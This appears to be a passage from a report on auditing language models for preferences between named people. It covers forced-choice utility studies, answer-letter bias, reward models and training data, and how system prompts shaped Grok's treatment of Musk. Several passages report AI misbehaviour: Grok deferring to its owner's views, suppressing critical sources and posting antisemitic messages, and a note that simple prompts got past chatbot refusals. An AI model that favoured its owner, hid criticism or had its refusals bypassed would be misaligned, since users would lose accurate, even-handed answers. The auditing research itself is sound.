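One critic tested how much the interpretation of the questions matters by rewording them and rerunning part of the study with its released code. The original questions asked about people from different countries whose lives were saved. The reworded ones also said that the people in the other option would die. GPT-4o's choices equated one Japanese life with 6.2 American lives under the original wording and 1.7 under the new wording. A similar ratio between atheists and Christians fell from 5.9 to 1.4. The order of the groups stayed the same in both cases.

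Mazeika and colleagues replied that they had meant the question to be about the state of the world implied by a piece of news, so a different wording describes a different state and need not give the same utilities. They had also tried several phrasings of their own, with similar results. In the published checks, they translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options, asked for the preference in other words, and placed the questions after long, unrelated programming tasks. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly.

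Both sides can be right, because a correlation measures whether the utilities keep their relative positions. Suppose a new wording shrinks every gap between utilities by 30% and leaves the slopes unchanged. The old and new utilities are then perfectly correlated. But with a slope of 0.25, a gap that falls from 1 to 0.7 lowers the exchange rate from 55 to 16. The evidence therefore supports the order of the options much better than it supports any particular ratio.

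### Choices that hide indifference

A forced choice produces a winner even when the model has no preference. *Mind the Gap* measured how often models avoid choosing when they are allowed to. It had 24 models compare pairs of abstract values, such as truthfulness and privacy, with "equal preference" and "depends" as extra options. Depending on the model, 48.2% to 100% of answers were neutral. In concrete dilemmas, the models differed widely. Llama models mostly still chose a side, while versions of a small Mistral model almost never did.

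Defenders of forced choices answer that the method already allows for indifference. A person who doesn't care which of two gifts they get will pick either one, and over many repetitions the answers should split evenly. The Thurstonian fit then gives both options the same mean. This reply works well for true indifference, but less well when the answer is "it depends". A model might have a clear rule, such as helping whichever senator is more seriously ill, and lack only the facts needed to apply it. If it has to answer anyway, it may rely on associations with the names, and the fit will record that as a preference between the senators.

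Offering a neutral option can also show which preferences are firm. *Mind the Gap* compared models' rankings of abstract values with their forced choices in concrete dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation was about 0.2 when both parts used forced choices. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could give neutral answers about the abstract values, which left only the comparisons where it chose a side anyway. When the dilemmas allowed neutral answers too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few decisive answers remained. An auditor who wants to know whether a model favours Halloway should therefore ask with and without a neutral option, and treat a preference that appears both times as stronger evidence.

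### When the model just picks a letter

Reversing the order of the options is the usual remedy for a model that favours one letter. If a model always answers A, it picks Halloway 10 times out of 10 when she is option A and 0 times out of 10 when she is option B, or 50% overall.

When two options were close in value, GPT-4o tended to answer A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer B, whichever option had that label. Mazeika and colleagues interpret such answers as a way of expressing indifference. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered A in either order. When the researchers changed the sum to $1,000 or $10,000, it chose the same option in either order, which suggests that it was close to indifferent between $3,000 and the car. Across many models, counting these answers as even splits also made the utilities better at predicting other choices.

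Won, Jang and Kim (2026) show in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* that this interpretation is not always safe. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas with no correct answer, 40 times each, with the labels reversed in half the trials. They measured each model's decisiveness by averaging |P − 0.5| × 2 over the dilemmas, where P is the share of answers for one side. This index is 0 if the model's answers split evenly on every dilemma and 1 if it always takes the same side on each one.

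DeepSeek V4 Flash appeared almost perfectly neutral, with an index of 0.06, but its most common letter was the same in both orders on all 18 dilemmas. When Won and colleagues let it reason first, this happened on only 4 dilemmas and the index rose to 0.63. Claude Opus 4.8 repeated its letter on 11 dilemmas through Anthropic's command-line program, on 7 through the API, and on 4 with reasoning switched on. An indifferent model should switch sides at random with or without reasoning, so at least some of the apparent neutrality came from the test conditions.

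Won and colleagues do not claim that the answers with reasoning reveal a model's true values. They advise reporting how often the letter stays the same alongside any measure of preference. Some repetition is normal, since even a model that answered at random would have the same most common letter in both orders on about 34% of their dilemmas.

In an audit of named people, the main risk is that a biased model looks fair, because always picking the same letter pulls everyone's utilities together. A fixed preference for a letter is much less likely to create an apparent preference for one person, since asking in both orders cancels it. When a model consistently chooses the same person in both orders, the direction of its preference is fairly robust.

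### Letting the model reason first

Most of the evidence in *Utility Engineering* comes from single-letter answers. One of the study's authors has said that letting models reason before they choose brings the exchange rates much closer to 1, but gave no figures. The author likened the difference between the two kinds of answer to the one psychologists draw between quick, intuitive judgements and slower, deliberate ones.

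Steeper utility curves may explain this. A model that reasons about the question may notice that 30 years is three times 10 years and choose the larger benefit almost every time, whoever receives it. That would steepen the curves and move the exchange rate between people towards 1, even if the gap between their curves stayed the same. An auditor could test this by fitting the slopes with and without reasoning.

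How the product uses the model also matters. The single-letter test more closely resembles a classifier that outputs one label per application than a chatbot that reasons for a minute before it answers. But reasoning doesn't guarantee fairness, since it barely changed the biased associations of two models that Apsel and Jones tested.

### One ranking or several

The Thurstonian fit assumes that each model has one ranking, with random variation in its answers. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) suggests that a model can instead have several rankings and switch between them from one answer to the next.

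The idea comes from voting theory. Suppose three voters rank three candidates as x, y, z; as y, z, x; and as z, x, y. Each voter is consistent, yet a majority prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. A language model learns from text by millions of people who disagree, so its answers might form the same kind of cycle.

Chawla and colleagues had seven open-weight models compare items within four sets of 50: jokes, types of people in a fatal road accident, cities by population and atoms by half-life. They tested every pair in both orders and with several wordings. When asked who should die in the accident, GPT-OSS 20B made choices that fit no single ranking. It chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

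The researchers first tested whether random variation around one ranking could explain such results. If so, a model that prefers x to y 60% of the time and y to z 70% of the time should prefer x to z at least 70% of the time. The models broke this rule far too often in nearly every case. However, the test assumes that all options are equally variable. *Utility Engineering* gives each option its own standard deviation, which permits some of these violations. Separate standard deviations still don't permit the circle in GPT-OSS's answers, because in a Thurstonian fit the option with the higher mean must win more than half the time.

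A mixture of several rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. In the accident dilemmas, the effective number of rankings was 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, 2.6 for the human participants, 1.9 for Gemma 3 12B and exactly 1 for the newer Gemma 4 31B.

Some of the extra rankings probably reflect patchy knowledge or different ways of guessing rather than different values. OLMo 3 7B had an effective number of 4.9 even when it compared the populations of American cities, which have only one correct order. All seven models are also fairly small. Mazeika and colleagues found a low rate of contradictions in the largest models, which suggests that one ranking may describe bigger models better.

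If a model does switch between rankings, an average can mislead. Suppose 60% of its answers rank the senators by integrity and firmly favour Halloway, while the other 40% rank them by popularity and firmly favour Renn. The average shows a mild preference for Halloway, even though no user gets an answer that expresses one.

### Whether the preferences affect behaviour

A model's answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence of how it would advise a hospital or a charity, even if they imply that it values one celebrity's health thousands of times as much as another's. The researchers replied to this kind of objection by comparing the model to a person who says they hate everyone from a certain country. Most people would be worried, they argued, without waiting to see whether the person acted on it.

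Mazeika and colleagues tested whether utilities carry over to open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. This shows that the preferences do not depend on the A-or-B format. But a model can easily tell that the museum question is hypothetical.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' preferences affect their ordinary work. They first fitted utilities for seven recent models, covering policies and saving the lives of people of different religions and nationalities and of different animal species. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of new choices on average. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. The instructions said that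 if a model's entry won, the sponsor would fund a certain outcome, which was among the model's favourites in one version and among those it had ranked lowest in the other. Three judge models compared the two entries without knowing which was which.

The entries written for a favourite outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), so there was no detectable effect. When the instructions stressed that the work had to be excellent, entries won 76.8% of the time, with a clear improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so the models could write better entries and the judges could tell the difference. Models also wrote somewhat worse when winning would fund something plainly harmful. That effect did not depend on the models' own rankings, and may come from training against helping with harm.

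This is good evidence that a model does not work harder for the outcomes it ranks highly. It is less informative about unfair treatment of individuals, which rarely depends on effort. A model that screens applications can disadvantage someone just by choosing another person. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on the quality of their work. Donation advice is a choice between recipients, so it is much closer to the forced-choice test than an essay is.

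Wang and colleagues gave the choices a consequence by making models do the tasks they picked. The preferences were strong and often shared across models. Across 20 models, the gap between the most and least popular types of question was usually large enough that a model would choose the most popular about 97% of the time. Models preferred explaining concepts to making ethical judgements, and avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear. More capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences, which Mazeika and colleagues had also found for hypothetical outcomes.

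These results make it harder to dismiss all forced choices as meaningless, since the model's pick determined what it did next. But the options were tasks, and preferring one type of question to another differs from preferring one person's welfare to another's. Developers also have much more reason to train models against preferences between people. An equivalent test for people would have the model choose which of two applicants to recommend and then write the recommendation.

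### What an auditor can conclude from a ranking

A forced-choice ranking can show that a model tends to choose one person over another under particular conditions. The auditor should report those conditions as part of the finding, including the wording, the model version, the system prompt and whether the model could reason. For each pair, the auditor should also report how often each person won, how often the model chose the same answer letter when the order of the names changed, and how often it chose a neutral option if there was one.

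Exchange rates need more caution. An auditor who publishes one should also report the slopes, the range of amounts tested and a confidence interval, and it is better to leave out a rate far outside that range. An exchange rate of 10,000 is not evidence that a model would sacrifice 10,000 years of one person's life for one year of another's.

Whether a ranking is unfair depends on the standard. Yousafzai and Putin are not a matched pair, and accurate descriptions of their records would differ greatly, but the question was about their wellbeing. Many people would say that a year of good health counts the same whoever gets it, and by that standard any consistent ranking is a fault. Others would accept a ranking that reflects how a leader's survival affects everyone else. To test whether such effects explain a model's ranking, the auditor can add that the benefit will affect no one else, or compare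 people who hold no office.

A ranking is also useful for comparing versions of a model, as long as the questions stay the same. Mazeika and colleagues used forced choices this way when they retrained a model to match a simulated citizens' assembly.

Suppose an auditor writes 50 questions that ask a model whether Senator Halloway or Senator Renn should receive some benefit, and asks each one repeatedly with the names in both orders. The model consistently picks Halloway on 31 questions and Renn on 7. On the other 12, it picks the same option letter, A or B, in both orders. When the auditor adds a neutral option, the model chooses it on 43 questions, Halloway on 6 and Renn on 1. The auditor then tests the product itself, which sorts mail to senators by urgency. Swapping the senators' names in 400 pieces of mail makes no measurable difference to how the product sorts them.

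The auditor can report that the model leans towards Halloway when it has to choose, usually declines to choose when allowed to, and shows no sign of the preference when it sorts letters. If the operator later uses the same model to decide which senator's request gets the last free appointment, the auditor should test that task directly, because the letter-sorting result doesn't show whether the preference will affect it.

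## Tracing the difference to training text and human feedback

If a model consistently favours Ingrid Halloway over Tobias Renn, it may have learned to do so from its pretraining text or from later human ratings of its answers. Ideally, auditors would train four models, one for each combination of two bodies of text and two sets of ratings. If Halloway's advantage changed with the text but not with the ratings, the text would be the cause. Most auditors can't afford the pretraining, so they compare existing models.

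| Comparison | What changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A base model and its instruction-tuned version | Everything after pretraining | Base models follow instructions badly, so some tests barely work on them |
| Small and large models from one family | Size | Does not separate the two stages |
| Models from different countries | Text, raters and guidelines | All of them change at once |
| Different base models trained on the same ratings | Pretraining only | Few exist, and most are small |
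| One model with some training data removed or added | That data | Removing a rated text removes its rating too |

Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version comes closest to separating the stages, but the result is easy to misread.

### Neutral feedback can preserve a preference

Raters who treat both senators alike do not necessarily remove a preference that the model learned from text. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, set out the standard formula for the ideal result of training with a reward model:

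P(tuned) ∝ P(base) × exp(β × r)

P is the probability of an answer, r is the score that the reward model gives it, and β sets how strongly the training favours high scores. To apply this to the senators, treat every biography as either warm or not, and let d(a) be the extra reward that a warm biography of senator a earns. Training multiplies the odds of a warm biography by exp(β × d(a)). If G is the gap between the logarithms of the two senators' odds, then

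G(tuned) = G(base) + β × [d(Halloway) − d(Renn)]

G(base) comes from pretraining, and everything after the plus sign comes from feedback. If the reward model treats the senators alike, the bracket is zero and feedback leaves the gap from pretraining unchanged.

Percentages can hide this. In both rows below, neutral feedback multiplies the odds of a warm biography by 20 for each senator.

| Warm biographies before feedback | After feedback | Gap in percentage points |
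|---|---|---|
| Halloway 3%, Renn 1% | Halloway 38%, Renn 17% | Grows from 2 to 21 |
| Halloway 75%, Renn 50% | Halloway 98%, Renn 95% | Shrinks from 25 to 3 |

An auditor who looked only at the percentages would blame the raters in one case and credit them in the other, although the raters treated the senators alike in both. The formula won't predict a result exactly, because real training doesn't fully reach the ideal and also uses sample answers, but it is still a good reason to compare odds as well as percentages.

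### Names already matter in base models

In the 2026 name-swap audit by Elbouanani and colleagues, base models favored the same political groups as instruction-tuned models. Base models have had no human feedback, so pretraining must at least partly determine which groups are favored.

The size of the change is much less certain. Elbouanani and colleagues report that instruction tuning lowered the average strength of the name effect from 0.432 to 0.346. But they give the same two figures for the variation in scores between languages, and two different measures are unlikely to match to three decimal places in both groups of models. The effect size they report for the drop, a Cohen's d of 0.086, is also exactly 0.432 minus 0.346, which would be correct only if the standard deviation were 1. In the same passage, they also describe the bias of base models as "attenuated", which would reverse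 the finding.

A plot of Llama 3 70B with and without instruction tuning does show a reduction, so the claim is probably right. The researchers have released their code and data, so anyone can recompute the figure. They acknowledge that even a correct figure would be a net effect, since tuning can weaken some associations and add others. Like the audit's other averages, it would not show how much names change the answers.

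Comparisons by size and country are consistent with the same explanation but don't prove it. Larger models had stronger name effects, perhaps because they absorb more of the associations in their training text. Newer Qwen models also had slightly stronger effects than older ones of the same size (0.217 against 0.182). Models from the United States, China, Canada and France shared the main political pattern. Their developers probably did not share raters, but much of their training text comes from the same English-language web. Aya, a Canadian model whose developers relied heavily on data translated from English, had name effects about as strong in other languages as in English. This suggests that training data causes the effects, but doesn't show which stage of training is responsible.

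In 2020, Vered Shwartz and colleagues described "latent name artifacts" in early language models, where a first name such as "Donald" could carry associations from a famous person with that name. Those models had not been trained on human ratings.

The utilities fitted to forced choices also point towards a shared source. The growing similarity that Mazeika and colleagues found between larger models' utilities is what we would expect if the models were all learning from similar text. However, part of the convergence may come from better measurement. Larger models also answer more consistently, and the correlation between a model's score on a general knowledge test and how well a single set of utilities predicted its choices was about 0.76. Random variation makes any two rankings look less alike:

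observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

If a pair of small models and a pair of large models each have a true correlation of 0.8, but reliability is 0.5 for the small models and 0.9 for the large ones, the observed correlations are 0.40 and 0.72. The large models appear to agree much more, although the underlying agreement is the same. The main experiment is also only indirect evidence about named people, because it covered general outcomes.

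### Why base models can look more even-handed

Rozado found a milder slant in base models' descriptions of public figures, whereas base models had the stronger effects in the name-swap audit. The two tests used different tasks, so these results don't necessarily conflict.

In a labelling test, even a base model that cannot write a coherent biography can assign probabilities to "positive" and "negative", and its associations with the name will affect those probabilities. A request for a description constrains the model's output far less. Rozado suggests that base models may look milder only because much of their text is incoherent, which makes any slant harder to measure. If a judge model marks 40% of the texts as neutral because they make no sense, a real difference of 0.20 will appear as 0.12.

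Base models also imitate many kinds of writer. One continuation of "Tobias Renn is" may read like a campaign leaflet and the next like a court report, and their average tone can be close to neutral. An instruction-tuned model writes as the same assistant nearly every time. If a base model rarely writes openly warm text, even neutral feedback can turn a small gap into a large one, as in the example of 3% and 1%.

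So pretraining can supply the association while later training makes it visible in prose. Neither study rules out that feedback also adds a slant of its own. A better test would give the same pair of models both tasks, with a few sample biographies in the base model's prompt to keep it on topic.

### What the training text contains

Pretraining can be the source only if the training text describes people differently, and there is some evidence that Wikipedia does. In *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, Rozado (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rate the sentiment towards 1,628 political terms, mostly the names of politicians, journalists and institutions, in a sample of paragraphs from English Wikipedia. Right-of-centre figures appeared in somewhat more negative contexts than left-of-centre ones. This was true of American presidents, members of Congress, governors and Supreme Court justices, and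 of Western prime ministers, but the difference was negligible for British members of parliament.

The judge's input included the names, so some of the difference may come from GPT-3.5 Turbo itself. Rozado avoided this problem in a separate analysis in the same report. He used an older algorithm, word2vec, to calculate from Wikipedia alone which words appear in similar contexts, then measured how close the political names were to a standard list of positive and negative words. The difference was in the same direction. When he repeated the measurement on OpenAI's word representations, the two sets of associations were mildly to moderately correlated.

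That correlation does not show that Wikipedia caused OpenAI's associations. Rozado acknowledges that something else could have influenced both, and news coverage and the politicians' own records are obvious candidates. The British exception offers a way to test the influence of Wikipedia's wording. If that influence is strong, a politician's party should affect models' descriptions of British members of parliament less than their descriptions of members of Congress.

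The date of the text may matter too. Kellogg Insight's *Is Wikipedia Biased?* reports on a study of 70,000 articles about American politics, which leaned Democratic in the site's early years. The lean slowly averaged out, mainly because newer articles were less slanted or slanted the other way. Revisions to existing articles contributed only slightly.

Models now write reference works, and later models may learn from them. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compares Wikipedia's biographies of 1,614 American politicians with those in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model. A classifier estimated how likely each sentence's author was to support conservatives or liberals. For example, Wikipedia reports that Governor Mike DeWine signed an abortion bill. Grokipedia adds that he is "a longstanding pro-life advocate", and the estimated probability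 of a conservative author rises from almost 0 to almost 1.

In February 2026, Grokipedia's version read as more conservative for 89% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats. Voting records for the 1,022 politicians who had served in Congress suggest that this wasn't simply favouritism towards one party. The author's apparent leaning followed the politician's own ideology in both encyclopedias, but about twice as steeply in Grokipedia (a slope of 0.437 against 0.210). The most liberal politicians' biographies read as further left in Grokipedia, and the most conservative ones read as further right. Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. They also warn that the classifier cannot distinguish taking a side from describing a position, but in either case a model can exaggerate what its sources contain.

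Most developers keep their training data secret, but a few publish it. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used two language models to classify documents sampled from six open datasets as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
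| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining of OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | Sample answers for OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Dolci DPO | Preferred and rejected answers for OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents were more common than right-leaning ones in all six datasets. The data for later training contained less political text, but that text was more one-sided. A count of articles by news outlet, which needed no classifier, also found more from left-leaning outlets in three of the four pretraining datasets. But an outlet's general leaning does not show how it covers a particular politician.

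Ceron and colleagues then compared the data with the models' positions on eight policy areas, such as migration and welfare, and found an average correlation of 0.88. As a base model, OLMo 3 already had a correlation of 0.92 with its main pretraining data. After it was trained on the sample answers, its correlation with them was only slightly higher, at 0.96. The high correlation before this later training suggests that pretraining is the main source of policy positions, at least in this one family of models.

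The high correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the four pretraining datasets also resemble one another, with an average correlation of 0.96. If a model correlates at 0.88 with its own dataset, and that dataset correlates at 0.96 with another, then the model must correlate with the other dataset at

0.88 × 0.96 − √[(1 − 0.88²)(1 − 0.96²)] ≈ 0.71

or more, even if it never read a word of it. There are also only eight policy areas, and the researchers themselves say that correlation does not establish cause.

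Changing the training data is a more direct test. Someone who controls that data can plant a sentiment towards a named politician. Rozado included two models because they had been tuned on partisan material, and their text favoured public figures on the same political side as that material. However, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) found that extra pretraining on partisan text was not enough to make models extremely partisan.

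### What raters can add

The clearest evidence about raters and named politicians comes from a small Polish model that scores the emotional tone of text. In *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models*, Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2024) trained the model on 10,000 social media texts rated by 20 people, most of them graduate students in psychology, then gave it the names of 24 well-known politicians. The names alone scored between 42.3 and 56.6 on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher scores mean a more positive tone. Politicians from the ruling right-wing coalition scored lowest on average, 5.8 points below those from the centrist Civic Coalition.

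The researchers next removed the 459 training texts that mentioned these politicians, less than 6% of the training set, and retrained the model. The gap between the two coalitions fell to 1.6 points. Party and gender now explained 42.1% of the variation in the names' scores, down from 66.5%.

Plisiecki and colleagues conclude that much of the bias came from the raters. That is plausible, but removing a text removes its wording as well as its rating, so the wording could also have contributed. They blame the ratings mainly because the average score of the texts about a politician did not explain the model's score for that politician's name. But raters produced that average too, so a rater who marked down a politician's texts would also have lowered it. A cleaner test would keep every text and have new raters score it with the names hidden. The bias that remained after the removal may come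 from the model's pretraining or from texts about other people, such as one politician's twin brother.

The raters' politics did not reliably predict how the model scored the parties. All 15 raters who answered a later questionnaire supported gay people's freedom to live as they wish, yet the model did not favour the left over the far-right opposition party Konfederacja. It scored all the opposition parties above the government, which may reflect dislike of the government more than a left or right position. The questionnaire had only two questions and was anonymous, so raters' answers could not be matched to their scores.

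Raters were told to judge the emotion they read in the text, not their own reaction to it, but this did not prevent the problem either. For chatbots, the developers write the guidelines and hired raters interpret them. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) notes that poor documentation makes it hard to trace a model's behaviour to a particular choice. An auditor with access to a developer should ask what instructions raters received about public figures and whether they could see the names.

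### What reward models do with names

A reward model learns from ratings, much as the Polish model did, but it starts out as a language model that already has associations. To test how much those associations matter, Christian and colleagues trained reward models on identical ratings, starting from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They then had the models score possible one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama versions gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma versions to words about love and relationships. The base models already differed in the same way.

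More ratings narrowed the gap, but the two became close only after roughly 100,000 comparisons. Versions built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after that many. So a bias that seems to come from feedback may partly come from the reward model's pretraining, and replacing the raters would not remove that part.

Other studies test how reward models treat different people or groups, but they don't vary which public figure the text describes. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026), three reward models scored identical answers under different descriptions of the user. The scores changed substantially, and one model gave its highest scores when the user was described as distressed and vulnerable, while another gave its lowest. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) examines which demographic groups' opinions reward models favour. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026)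 tests for stereotypes and finds that a high rank on a general benchmark does not predict good results on social questions.

No reward-model study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have swapped the names of real people in otherwise identical answers. Without such a test, it is hard to say how much of the bias in a finished model comes from feedback.

An auditor could run this test on any open reward model, but it needs more than one text per person. In the example below, the reward model scores a warm and a cold biography of each senator, and the wording of each biography is the same for both senators.

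| | Warm text | Cold text | Extra reward for warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halloway | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Renn, reward model A | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Renn, reward model B | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

Both reward models give Renn's warm biography half a point less than Halloway's. But when a user asks about Renn, the assistant can only choose between texts about him. Reward model A rewards warmth about Renn as much as warmth about Halloway, while reward model B hardly rewards it for Renn. Model B's lower reward for warmth is the difference in the bracket of the formula above. The overall level of the scores matters when the assistant chooses whom to mention, for example when a user asks for the name of an effective senator. Reward scores have no common unit, so an auditor should not compare their sizes across reward models.

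### Whether fame itself raises regard

Reward models tend to score common words higher, much as people often come to like things they see repeatedly. In the 2025 study by Christian and colleagues, all ten reward models gave more common words higher scores as answers to a question asking for the best thing ever. Seven of the ten also did so when the question asked for the worst thing ever, so the effect is not just a result of common words being more pleasant. If this extends to names, a well-known politician would have a small advantage over an obscure one that didn't depend on what either had done.

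The companies in the 2026 name-swap audit give this idea some support, since Google, Microsoft and Coca-Cola had the three highest scores. The politicians fit it badly, because Donald Trump, one of the most famous people in the world, had the lowest score. Fame may instead give a model more associations with a name, which can raise or lower the score. This also fits the earlier finding that most of the difference between politicians disappeared when invented names replaced theirs.

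To test this, an auditor needs to measure how well a model knows each person. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) introduces one such measure, called NameRank. The model is given a person's role, field and employer, and gets credit only for specific facts beyond those. One group of 80 people, listed as authors in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5, scored no higher than invented people used as controls, so appearing on a well-known document evidently does not make someone known to a model.

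With a recognition score for each politician, the auditor can check whether better-known politicians have higher name scores and, separately, whether their scores are further from zero in either direction. If only the distance from zero increases, fame strengthens the effect of whatever the model has learned about a person but does not make it treat famous people more favorably in general.

Neither result would prove that fame is the cause, because the model may be responding to what made a senator famous. Halloway may be well known because she reopened the harbour, and Renn because he took a bribe. It would help to compare senators with similar records but different amounts of press coverage, and to repeat the test on successive versions of a model as a new senator becomes better known.

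## Tracing the difference to the developer's instructions and the model's identity

Most auditors can't afford to retrain a model to find the source of a preference, but changing its instructions costs almost nothing. If a chatbot favours Ingrid Halloway, the cause may be a line in the system prompt, the pages its search tool returns, or the model's information about which company made it. If removing one of these makes the difference disappear, the difference comes at least partly from deployment. Otherwise, it probably comes from training.

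### Comparing the product with the bare model

Most developers sell access to their models through a programming interface, or API, which lets other software send text to a model and receive an answer. The API normally leaves out the public chatbot's system prompt, and the caller can add one and switch web search on or off. An auditor can therefore start with the bare model and add the parts of the product one at a time. In this invented example, a model writes 400 pairs of poems praising Halloway and Tobias Renn in each set-up:

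| Set-up | Halloway's poem is warmer |
|---|---|
| API only | 58% |
| API with the published system prompt | 59% |
| API with the prompt and web search | 70% |
| Public product | 81% |

The 58% in the first row points to training. The system prompt adds one point, which could easily be chance, since the difference between two such percentages has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Search adds another 11. The last 11 come from something in the product that the auditor has not reproduced, perhaps an unpublished instruction or a different version of the model. (A new account keeps stored memories out of the comparison.)

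Some causes work only in combination. An instruction to ignore certain sources has no effect until the model has sources to ignore, so an auditor who tested the prompt with search off would think it harmless. To check for this, the auditor also needs a run with search but no prompt. If that run gives 58%, the extra 11 points come from the prompt and search together.

Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) describes a study of the 2026 US midterm elections in which researchers used APIs to ask OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 which candidate to vote for in nearly 500 races. With search on, GPT chose the Democrat in 97% of its answers and Grok chose the Republican in 92%. Without search, in a sample of 30 races, GPT still chose the Democrat 24 times, while Grok declined to choose 27 times and picked the Democrat in the other three. GPT's preference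 therefore came mostly from the model itself, while Grok's depended on what it searched for and found.

Even an API may not give access to the model without added instructions. One request to Grok's API included about 1,240 extra tokens (fragments of words) that the researchers could neither see nor remove. If those tokens were instructions, the test without search did not isolate the effect of training either. The consumer apps also refused the question that the APIs answered. OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect what ChatGPT's users normally experience, which is fair for direct requests for a recommendation. But Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, who worked on the study, says simple prompts got past the apps' refusals and produced similar recommendations.

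### February 2025: an instruction about Musk and Trump

Several well-documented changes in how Grok treats Elon Musk, the owner of its developer, show how much an outsider can learn about causes. In February 2025, users of X noticed an instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change. He said that an employee hired from OpenAI had made it without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that the company reversed it as soon as people pointed it out.

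The instruction removed one kind of criticism from the material that Grok used, but did not make Grok praise anyone. Missing criticism is harder for a user to notice than praise. Grok was not reliably favourable to either man at the time. Days earlier, xAI had patched Grok to stop answers that both men deserved the death penalty, and when Nolan asked Grok the misinformation question, its answer was that Musk did amplify disinformation.

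This is the clearest of the Grok cases because the public could read the instruction and the company admitted it. There is less evidence about the next change. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reports that by 13 April, Grok had stopped naming Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X and instead said the question was hard to settle. The Decoder saw the consistency of the new answers as a sign of deliberate modification. Both Grok 2 and Grok 3 gave them, which suggests a shared cause such as an instruction, since xAI would have had to retrain each model separately. The cause is not public, and xAI may have had a good reason for the change, because "biggest spreader" is difficult to measure.

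In such cases, an auditor can ask the same questions every day and compare the date of any jump in the answers with the dates of prompt edits and releases. The programmer Lucas Hansen explained to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, that changing a system prompt can alter a model's answers quickly, without a full update. Retraining usually arrives with a new version. With 100 answers a day, a rise from 20% to 40% in how often a given answer appears is about three standard errors and would stand out immediately. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% with the same confidence would take about 1,250 answers before the change and another 1,250 after it.

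### July 2025: searching for Musk's opinions

On 7 July 2025, xAI instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid well-substantiated claims that are politically incorrect. Neither instruction names anybody, but both can affect how a model treats individuals. If newspapers are harsher towards Renn than towards Halloway, a model that discounts newspapers will treat Renn better than before, whether or not the newspapers are right.

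Two days later xAI released Grok 4, and users found that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. The programmer Simon Willison (*Grok*, 2025) reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked Grok for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The log showed that Grok searched the web for Musk's stance, then searched Musk's posts on X, and then answered "Israel". In another user's test, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

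Willison read Grok's new system prompt and found no mention of Musk. Its instruction for controversial questions was to find sources representing all sides. His best guess was that Grok treated Musk's views as a guide to its own because it had information that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI. Changing the question from "who do you support" to "who should one support" produced a long comparison of both sides, which fits this explanation.

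xAI's account was much the same. On 15 July it said that Grok, when asked what it thought, reasoned that an AI has no opinion and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said. The company added an instruction to give independent analysis and not to rely on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Two days before, a developer's comment in the prompt had promised "a fix to the underlying model", according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). That suggests that xAI itself put the cause partly in training and was using the prompt as a temporary repair.

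Published prompts are not always complete, however. When Grok posted antisemitic messages on X on 8 July, xAI looked for the cause by ablation (removing or changing parts of a system to see which matter). It blamed three lines, including one about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison points out that this line is missing from xAI's published prompt history, and that xAI was updating the public copy by hand. Another line was an instruction to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering. In a thread full of insults about a politician, that could make Grok hostile to the politician even if no instruction mentioned them.

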